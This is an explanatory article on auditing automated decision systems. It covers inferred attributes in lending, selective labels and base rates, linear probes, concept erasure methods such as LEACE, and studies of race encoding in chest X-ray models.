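# Auditing Learned Representations and Inferred Attributes in Automated Decision Systems

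## What a decision system infers about a person before it decides

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a candidate, offer extra medical care or investigate a benefits claim. Some systems only apply rules officials wrote in advance. Others use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, distinguishes two ways to use machine learning for decisions. A developer can train a model to imitate judgments people used to make, such as essay grades. Or the developer can train it to predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, and use the prediction to determine the decision.

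A learned system usually produces intermediate outputs between receiving data and making a decision, such as a score, a category, a summary, or a few lines of written reasoning. Some are inferred attributes, which are statements about the person that the person never supplied, such as "likely female" or "high fraud risk". Others are latent representations, which are unlabeled lists of numbers that a trained model uses to encode its input. Engineers call these activations or embeddings. A mistake in either can lead to someone being denied a loan, and it can also stay on file and affect the next decision about the same person.

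### One loan application

A hypothetical nurse applies for a personal loan. She has worked without a break for six years, picking up shifts through three agencies. None of the agencies pays her at regular intervals, and the amount differs every time. The lender asks for access to her bank account. The pipeline that handles her application in this example is a composite of designs that financial firms and researchers have published.

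Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to lenders and apps, starts with the text and amount of each bank transaction. Its models turn the text "ACH CREDIT JPM PAYROLL", for example, into the label "Income" (Manning, 2025, *How we built LendScore*). Both the text and the label are named values, so anyone who opens the file can read them and say whether they are right. Plaid then combines the labelled transactions over 30, 60 and 90 days to get attributes such as average monthly inflow and income regularity.

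Plaid offers lenders a way to evaluate a borrower's employment and financial stability from cash-flow data, through the *Consumer Report* page in the software marketplace of FICO, the credit-scoring company. An evaluation of this kind might mistake irregular income for unstable employment. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the non-profit FinRegLab, helps show how, because it states its rule for deciding which deposits recur. A payment had to arrive weekly, every two weeks or monthly, exceed $50, and have at least three similar payments within some three-month period. Payments were similar if they had the same amount or a description that pointed to the same source. A nurse who works every week but is paid at irregular intervals would fail this rule on timing alone. Zhao and Cochran did not build an "unstable employment" label, though their simpler models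 used the stability of cash inflows, among other things, to predict default. A lender who built such a label on a similar rule would apply it to the nurse despite her steady work. Because the label would be a named value, she could object to it if the lender showed it to her.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes nuFormer, a model that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. The model breaks each transaction into tokens: one for the direction of the money, one for which of 21 size brackets the amount falls into, three for the date, and several for the description. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, processes the resulting sequence. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in customers' histories, then adjust it to predict default. At the last position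 in the sequence, the larger of the two versions tested produces a representation of the customer made up of 1,024 numbers. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers, so a customer who saw them would find nothing to object to. A pattern spread across many of them may encode "unstable employment", but reading the list can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the representation.

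A further network combines those numbers with 291 conventional features and produces a default score, which is again a named value. The learned representation made some of the hand-built transaction features redundant, and Braithwaite and colleagues found that they could remove 90% of the redundant ones with no loss in performance. Removing them gives the bank less to maintain, but it also leaves fewer readable features for anyone who wants to inspect the system.

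Plaid's own pipeline uses only named values at every stage. It feeds 145 attributes into a decision-tree model. Most describe cash flow, and the rest come from Plaid's network, including the number of lending apps a person has connected. More connected apps raise the predicted risk. The score ranged from 1 to 99 when Manning wrote, and now ranges from 1,000 to 2,000.

The nurse's score does not meet the lender's cutoff, so the lender turns her down. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. To help them, Plaid calculates how much each attribute pushed an applicant's score toward higher risk, and describes the five that pushed it most in stock phrases like "High volatility in account balances".

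The score then stays on file. Persistence here means that an inference outlasts the decision it was made for, and a later lender may treat it as a fact. Nubank's conventional features, for instance, include bureau scores, which a credit bureau calculated earlier from its own records. Plaid sells its reports through a subsidiary, Plaid Check, which is a consumer reporting agency, a firm that supplies lenders with information about people. If a second lender receives only the nurse's score, it has a named number but not the deposits behind it or the label "unstable employment", so she cannot correct that label with the second lender.

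A company can also reuse the unlabelled numbers directly across its own decisions. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the financial company Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, and adapted it to six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. For each task they either put a linear model on top of the finished representation or retuned a part of the network equal to 2–4% of its size, so most of the network is common to all six. If that common part encodes a customer misleadingly, the error could affect several decisions without anyone having written it down. Revolut's tests do not measure whether this happens in practice. Models of this type are no longer unusual, and *CADENCE* (2026) lists others at Visa, Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace.

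### What an audit can ask

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an AI audit as any evaluation of a system that is independent of its development and serves accountability. *Data Patching* (2026) points out that an auditor needs an object to examine and a standard to judge it by. The choice of standard matters because a formally correct audit can still miss whether a system is accurate. Most audits examine the decision. An auditor who instead examines an inference made partway through the pipeline has three questions to ask, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

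Whether anyone can see the inference depends first on access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out the usual terms for the types of access. An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and observe outputs. This would show that the nurse's score rises when her deposits come monthly, but not the label that connects the deposits to the score. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, so the auditor can see the 1,024 numbers but still has to find out what they encode. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation and data, which would include a rule about recurring deposits if someone had kept it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls this precondition auditability, meaning that the data, decisions and processes an audit needs must be available and traceable.

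Auditors can ask whether anyone can check the inference against the facts, and whether anyone can trace its effect on the decision, meaning whether the lender would have decided differently if the inference had been different. Plaid's reason codes partly help with tracing, since they are based on how much each attribute contributed to the score. For a latent representation, the more direct method is an intervention, which means deliberately editing the model's internal state to see whether the output changes.

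In the nurse's case, a code such as "Low inflow frequency relative to expenses", another of Manning's examples, could be visible, correctly identify what lowered her score, and accurately describe her deposits. It would still be wrong as a description of her working life.

### What there is to check against

Ground truth is the fact against which someone checks an inference. For some inferences, that fact already exists and a document can confirm it. Age is the clearest example, and whether the nurse had work on 1 March is nearly as clear. Even simple facts need some care in collection. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of height, which both men and women overstate on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. An auditor who took these self-reports as the truth would introduce an error that varies with gender.

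Other inferences are about the future. A default score, for example, can be tested only by waiting to see whether the borrower defaults. Whoever builds the score must choose how long to wait and what to count as default. Nubank counts customers who are 65 days late on a payment six months after the scoring date. Plaid counts payments that become 90 or more days overdue within a year, and Zhao and Cochran also count charge-offs, repossessions, foreclosures and bankruptcies in that period. Because of the delay, Nubank cannot train on its most recent transactions, and Braithwaite and colleagues could not compare every variant live. Even then, if a borrower given a 20% chance of default repays, that does not prove the score wrong. One can check such a score only over many people, by seeing whether about a fifth of those who received it default.

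A harder problem arises when the decision determines whether the fact becomes known. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge released that defendant. Lending has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to test a model against its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when the officers had approved someone the model would refuse, but there was no record when they had refused someone the model would accept, because no loan had been made.

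The size of the resulting gap is easy to work out. Suppose that officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and that the model would have accepted 120 of those 300. If all 120 would have defaulted, the model makes 120 more mistakes than the officers did on these people. If all 120 would have repaid, it makes 120 fewer. The comparison is therefore uncertain over a range of 240 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, however good the data on everybody else. D'Amour, discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the general form:

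width of the uncertainty = (1 + ℓ) × share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept

where ℓ is the cost of wrongly refusing a person relative to the cost of wrongly accepting one. In the example ℓ is 1.

Several methods narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the cases of the most lenient decision-maker, where most outcomes are on record, uses the model to reject the riskiest of them until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, and compares the failure rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues get tighter bounds by pooling both arms of a randomised trial. An exact figure requires an assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives one by assuming that, among people with the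 same recorded data, acceptance is unrelated to how they would have turned out. A loan officer who acts on something unrecorded in an interview breaks that assumption. Zhao and Cochran had no data on people whom every lender had turned down. They argue that the damage is limited because their sample covers all credit-score bands and includes people whom one lender rejected and another approved. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the people whom every lender rejects, who are the most likely to have a damaging label on file.

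"Unstable employment" poses a different problem, because no document states whether a person has it. It is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so somebody must define it before measuring it. It could mean a short contract, several employers, a gap in the past year, or a high chance of losing the job in the next. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a number. The procedure often uses a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict instead of the one that matters. For example, a model may predict the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need for it.

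They take two families of tests from the social sciences. Reliability tests check whether repeating a measurement gives the same result when the person has not changed. They cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching effectiveness rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that measured income over a rolling month from the date of the claim. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Rerunning the calculation with a different start date would have exposed the fault. The same simple test would work on the nurse, by moving the window two weeks and checking whether the label changes.

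Validity is whether a measurement captures the right thing, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. An auditor of the nurse's label would check whether the deposits cover what people mean by stable work (content validity), whether the label agrees with an established measure such as employers' records (convergent validity), and whether it actually measures something else, such as agency pay schedules (discriminant validity). Agreement with other scores is weak evidence if those scores have the same flaw. For example, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, counts new arrests as reoffending. It would probably agree well with any other tool that does the same, even though arrests and crimes are different things.

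Even if the score accurately predicts default, that doesn't establish whether the nurse's employment is unstable. Irregular deposits may well correlate with missed payments on average, whatever they reveal about anyone's job, so a lender could argue with some justification that predicting default is enough for its own purposes. Whether the label is true of the nurse's job starts to matter once it reaches someone making a different decision, such as a landlord or an employer.

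### Nine in ten right, half the flags wrong

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition of unstable employment and each applicant's true status is known. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 have unstable employment. A classifier correctly labels 90% of those 100 and 90% of the 900 whose employment is stable.

| | Flagged as unstable | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable employment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
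| Stable employment | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 180 people, but 90 of them have stable jobs, so half the flags are false. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, because most of the people it classifies are the 810 it correctly leaves unflagged. A program that never flagged anyone would also be 90% accurate.

This result depends on the base rate, the share of people who have the attribute. If half the applicants had unstable jobs, 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If only 2.3% did, roughly the default rate in Zhao and Cochran's data, fewer than one in five would be. To make nine in ten flags correct in the original example while still catching 90 of the 100 people with unstable jobs, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 900 with stable jobs, or about 1% instead of 10%.

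Selective labels make the problem harder to notice. If the lender refuses everyone with a flag and later learns only its customers' true employment, it will find that the classifier was right about 810 of 820, or 98.8%. That figure excludes all 90 people who were falsely flagged, because the lender turned them away.

Outsiders can seldom do this arithmetic from published figures. Ostroukhov and colleagues report only relative improvements over Revolut's earlier models, because the absolute values are commercially sensitive. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the measure. On credit scoring, their largest model improved on the old one by 12.4% in a measure of how well it ranks defaulters above everyone else, and by 130.2% in a measure that takes account of how many flags are correct. Neither figure gives the share of flagged customers who would have repaid. Nubank's income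 predictions improved by 7.54%, also in relative terms, and this figure does not show how often the predicted income is wrong.

### Which evidence answers which question

Several kinds of research examine these inferences, but most can answer only part of what an auditor would want to know. Theoretical work clarifies what can and cannot be concluded when a probe reads an attribute from a representation. In controlled experiments, researchers edit a model's internal state and check whether its decision changes, though the model they test is seldom one that has decided real cases. To find out whether inferences are true, researchers have to obtain stored profiles and compare them with the people they describe, which by itself reveals little about any decision. Investigators with inside access to a system in use can compare its scores with real outcomes, but usually for only one system in one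 place. Mathematical models are used to work out when error or harm compounds across decisions that rest on the same inference or on each other's results. Natural experiments measure the later effects of a credit flag by comparing people whose flag was removed, because of a rule or an accident of timing, with people whose flag remained. Laws and court files show what a person can demand to see and what happened when someone tried to correct it.

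## What theory says about reading an attribute off a model's internal state

Suppose an auditor wants to train a probe for gender on the 1,024 numbers that Nubank's model produces for each customer. The auditor collects customers whose gender another record establishes, runs their transactions through the bank's model, and stores the list of numbers that comes out for each of them, called h. A fitting method such as logistic regression then chooses a weight for every number in the list (together, w) and a constant b, so that

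w·h + b

tends to be positive for women and negative for men. The dot is an instruction to multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The bank's own model does not change during any of this. Finally, the auditor computes the same sum for customers who played no part in the fitting and counts how often its sign gives the right answer.

The training and test data have to be split by person. If a customer's March records helped to fit the probe and her April records tested it, the probe could score well by recognising the customer. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, kept all the images of one patient on the same side of the split. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes language models for the direction of cause and effect, keeps each question together with its reversed version. It also includes a control with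 shuffled labels, which shows what score a probe can reach when there is nothing to find.

The word "probe" has a second meaning in this field. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses it for functions that compare a black-box model's outputs across groups without reading its internal state.

### How much of the work the probe does itself

Suppose a probe correctly predicts an attribute for 97% of people outside its training data. The representation may encode the attribute in a form that is easy to read, or the probe may have had enough capacity and training examples to learn to compute it from other information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in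 its input.

Their test of this used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. No rule of grammar connects the words to these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising. They then defined

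selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task (97.3% against 97.2%) and is far better at memorising noise, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

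Random labels for individual customers would be useless as a control, because no probe could predict them for new people. Employers, shops and postcodes recur in bank data as words do in text, so an auditor could instead give every employer a random label and test whether the probe learns those labels too. If it does, its success at predicting gender may come from memorising employers.

Low selectivity is still only a reason to doubt a probe's result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain anything relevant to a random task. That assumption looks weak, because a representation that preserves the identity of its word already contains part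 of what a probe needs to memorise random labels.

A narrower control can test whether a probe relies only on a correlated feature. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might succeed merely by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat that control. An auditor could similarly shuffle gender labels among people in the same occupation to test whether a gender probe detects anything beyond occupation.

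### Encoded versus used

None of these controls shows whether the decision depends on the attribute. Suppose a model represents each applicant by two numbers. The average member of one group is at (3, 1) and the average member of the other is at (1, 1), so the averages differ only in the first number. Decision rule A has weights (0, 1), so its score is the second number alone. Rule B has weights (1, 1), so its score is the sum of the two.

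A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 separates the groups, giving them averages of +1 and −1. It works equally well whichever rule the lender applies, because the rule plays no part in fitting or testing the probe. To distinguish the rules, the auditor has to intervene, for example by setting everybody's first number to 2.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (2, 1) |
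| Average scores under rule A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Average scores under rule B | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

Rule A's scores stay as they were. Rule B's two averages meet at 3, which shows that the rule was using the attribute.

Real networks do encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word vectors that another developer had trained earlier for a different purpose. When the networks started from random vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, so tense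 was still about equally readable whether or not it could help.

They also built an artificial task in which the letter c appeared at random in half the strings and did not affect the answer. Probes detected whether the c was present well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller representations.

A bank's model could come to encode gender in a similar way. Gender may help Nubank's model in the first stage of its training, on customers' histories, even if it doesn't help predict default. The probe's finding would still be useful because, as Ravichander and colleagues note, probing shows what information is available to later users of a representation. Revolut uses one representation for six purposes. A credit model might ignore an attribute that a fraud model using the same representation relies on.

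In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its internal state. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT, Google's language model. They deleted the direction the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Since any large deletion does damage, they compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

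Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property from a model's internal state and how much removing that property hurt word prediction. For example, a probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2% when this information was deleted. Deleting detailed parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, but random deletion alone cut it to 56.5%, nearly half of that drop.

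The finding that BERT did not use information about phrase beginnings applies only to tests in which the word it had to predict was in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting this information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletion. They also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information. An auditor who edits only the last layer of a credit model could therefore miss an attribute that shaped the representation in earlier layers.

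In some newer models, too, an attribute is easier to read from the internal state than to control. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method often identified a word's category from the internal state of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but that editing the state along the same directions only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. In two Llama models, reading and control both worked fairly well. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy in another language model, but gave no reliable control over the falsehoods the model then produced.

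### Linear erasure and affine editing

The repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues used is a blunt tool, since it can remove hundreds of directions. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced a more exact method of the same name, starts from a proof about averages. Write Z for the attribute, with two groups, 1 and 0. No linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same answer if, and only if,

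average of h in group 1 = average of h in group 0

One direction of the proof follows from the fact that the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average representation. If the two groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average in both, so a linear predictor can predict group membership no better than one that ignores the representation. The result holds for any convex loss (a type of error measure), including the one used in logistic regression.

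Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, in mean squared distance:

edited h = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, P picks out the directions that vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes a single direction. In the example above, if the groups are the same size and the two numbers are uncorrelated, it sets everyone's first number to 2.

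The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. When the LEACE paper repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and had the greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had the greatest effect at layer 11. Parts of speech are easiest to read with probes in layers before layer 11.

Affine editing is a close relative that works on a model while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, who used it to shrink race and gender gaps in simulated résumé screening, begin by averaging a model's activations over inputs from each of two groups. They subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the attribute direction, u. The target is the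 midpoint between the groups along that direction:

m = ½(average of group 1 · u + average of group 2 · u)

At every layer, the edit moves each new activation v along u until v·u equals m. In the two-number example, u is (1, 0) and m is ½(3 + 1) = 2.

Ablation, a simpler edit, sets the component to zero. Under Rule B, both groups would then average 1. A lender with a cutoff of 2.5 would reject the average member of each group, whereas after the midpoint edit it would approve both. Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in practice when ablation damaged some models, including Google's Gemma-3, so badly that they could not give valid answers.

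Two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose the second number is 1 for everyone in one group, while in the other group it is 0 for half the people and 2 for the rest. After the edit, rule B gives everyone in the first group a score of 3, and gives half of the other group a 2 and half a 4. With a cutoff of 2.5, the lender accepts all of the first group but only half of the other. A nonlinear probe could also identify everyone's group by checking whether the second number is exactly 1.

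He and colleagues measured how much a nonlinear probe can recover after LEACE, using photographs of faces, 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance level. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used for the erasure, as the theorem requires, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

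### Deleting the wrong thing

When a method uses a probe to remove an attribute from a model's internal state, the probe's mistakes carry over to the removal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features of the main task even when the attribute's own features would give it 100% accuracy. This can happen because a common way to train a classifier is to find the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. If a task feature also separates those examples, using it widens the gap, so the trained probe uses it.

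In the two-number example, suppose the probe learns weights (2, 1) instead of (1, 0) because the second number also rose with group membership in its training sample. Deleting that direction around the overall average of (2, 1) moves a person at (3, 1) to (2.2, 0.6) and a person at (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.4). Rule A, which gave both people a score of 1 before the deletion, now gives them 0.6 and 1.4, so a rule that ignored the attribute now depends on it. If the auditor reruns the old probe, it gives both people the same value, so the removal appears to have worked.

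Kumar and colleagues found this in trained models too. They started with classifiers trained on data in which the attribute never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. One task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the author's gender as the attribute, and the other was to judge a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the attribute. Removing the attribute should have changed nothing, but accuracy eventually fell below 60% wherever the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for the removal.

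An auditor following the logic of *Amnesic Probing* would read that fall as proof that the classifiers used gender or race. Comparison with random directions would not necessarily expose the error, because the deleted directions carry information used for the task and random ones mostly don't. Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem either. On artificial text with a strong correlation, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the attribute in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. Kumar and colleagues suggest first trying the removal method on a model known not to use the attribute, a check any auditor could adopt.

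LEACE needs no trained probe, but it runs into a related problem when the attribute and the outcome are associated. He and colleagues studied the detection of collapsed lungs in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A perfect detector that gave 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would average 0.88 in one group and 0.11 in the other. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so a linear detector must either score patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube, or fail to distinguish patients with a collapsed lung from those without. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the attribute and the outcome are associated.

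The X-ray results supported this. After LEACE, a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and it detected treated cases less reliably than untreated ones. An attacker could still detect tubes in the erased data among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771. Its score across all patients, 0.804, did not reveal this because it was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. When He and colleagues instead erased the difference between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis, the detector's score recovered to 0.865, while the attacker's score among patients with the same diagnosis was almost unchanged at 0.767.

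If agency workers defaulted more often than employees, the same arithmetic would apply to a lender that erased agency work from its model's representation. A linear score could then have the same average for both groups, or it could treat people with the same prospects alike, but it could not do both and still predict default. The choice between them is a question of fairness that the mathematics doesn't settle.

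### Whether less leakage means less bias

Erasing an attribute is worthwhile only if making it less readable leads to better conclusions. Pan (2026), in *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, tested a version of this assumption in particle physics. Pan trained networks to identify particle jets from top quarks. One design split the representation into a channel for the physics and a channel for nuisance variation, such as errors in the detector's energy scale. Pan defined leakage as how well a probe could read the physics answer from the nuisance channel, and bias as the largest error in the estimated signal strength when the detector shifted in ways the statistical analysis had not allowed for.

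Across 18 trained models, the rank correlation between leakage and bias was 0.036, close to zero. Pan then set the rules for a confirmation test in advance and ran it once on fresh data, with three pairs of networks. Splitting the representation cut the probe's score by 0.318 to 0.336 in every pair and barely affected the main task. The bias rose in two pairs, from 0.0134 to 0.0224 and from 0.0048 to 0.0146, and fell in the third, from 0.0091 to 0.0055.

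Pan claims this only for the set-up tested, which is very different from lending. The leaked information was the answer to the task itself, whereas a fairness audit would look for race or gender. The bias was an error in one physical quantity, with no groups of people to compare. Three pairs are also too few to show how often such a mismatch occurs. Pan's tentative explanation may apply more widely. It is that the probe summarises the whole channel, while the final estimate can depend on small differences in the few score ranges richest in signal. A lender's refusals similarly depend on applicants near the cutoff, so leakage could fall on average while those applicants fared worse, though Pan's experiment does not test this.

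*LEACE* also tests erasure on a task closer to decisions about people, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession from BERT's representation of a short biography. Before erasure, the classifier was 79.3% accurate, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised members of a profession was 0.198. After erasure, a linear probe could only guess gender, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.3%, and the gap fell to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. LEACE had made the average representations of women and men equal across all the biographies, but the averages for female and male surgeons, for example, could still differ. A bank that erased gender and then retrained its default model, as banks regularly do, could similarly lose much of the benefit, even though a linear probe would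 still find no gender information in the erased representations.

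## Experiments on whether encoded race and gender change decisions

Two bodies of experiments test whether a model that encodes race or gender also uses it to make decisions. The older one studies networks that read medical scans, and the newer one studies language models that screen job applicants. The experiments on language models can go further because a researcher can change only the name on a résumé and see whether the model's answer changes.

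### Race in chest X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard image networks can identify a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists widely believed nobody could do. The study used three collections of chest X-rays covering about 209,000 patients, with self-reported race as the ground truth. Scores are on the same scale as those of He and colleagues, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients on unseen images from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from a different collection.

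Gichoya and colleagues spent much of the study looking for what the networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. In most cases a network did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with all of it. Networks could still predict race after a filter had removed so much of each image that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell it was an X-ray. The team never found the feature responsible, which makes it harder to remove race from an image before a model processes it.

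The result does not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks learned to predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions remained accurate at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to rely on confounders, other characteristics that happen to be more common in one racial group.

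Training a network to predict race shows only what information the images contain. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown any new disparity in diagnosis, but they suggested that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability" because earlier studies had found that such models missed disease more often in some groups. Their experiments did not connect those errors to the recognition of race.

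### Whether the diagnosis depends on race

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) looked for a connection between the race information a model encodes and its disease predictions. Gichoya and colleagues had also taken a network trained to detect disease, frozen it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its representation. This method, called a probe, cannot show whether the layer that predicts disease uses race. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a medical test that never misses a case but raises an unknown number of false alarms.

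They instead examined errors, training networks on two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to predict 14 labels, including "no finding". They set a single cutoff for all patients so that 20% of those who had a finding would wrongly get the "no finding" label. This error, which could leave a sick patient untreated, was more common among Black patients.

Black patients in these collections were also younger on average and had different rates of disease. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test images to make the racial groups equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. Separately, they tested each network on the other collection. The table gives the percentage of patients with a finding whom the network labelled "no finding".

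| Test images | Network trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| CheXpert, resampled | CheXpert | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 19 | 19 | 25 |

Resampling removes most of the gap, and swapping the training data barely changes it. Both results suggest that the gap came mainly from the composition of the test images rather than from something the networks had learned about race.

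Resampling did little to narrow the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. On CheXpert, the network detected 77% of effusions in White patients and 71% in Black patients before resampling, and 78% and 72% after. Use of race could explain the remaining gap, but so could differences that the resampling did not cover. A result on MIMIC-CXR makes use of race a little more plausible. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict race and sex alongside disease, the share of effusions it detected fell from 79% to 74% in Black patients and rose from 84% to 86% in White patients. The same change made little difference on CheXpert.

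*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes a more systematic version of this comparison. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it tends to accompany the disease. The method measures how strongly models encode an attribute and how fair their predictions are, then checks whether the two are correlated. Pan's particle-physics experiment used the same logic and found almost no correlation, so each application has to be tested separately.

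In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a larger scale, using six collections of chest X-rays from around the world and images of skin and eyes. They concluded that disease models use demographic shortcuts. Developers could correct the resulting gaps for patients like those in the training data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded demographic attributes less strongly often did better there. Hospitals therefore have a practical reason to probe a model before buying it.

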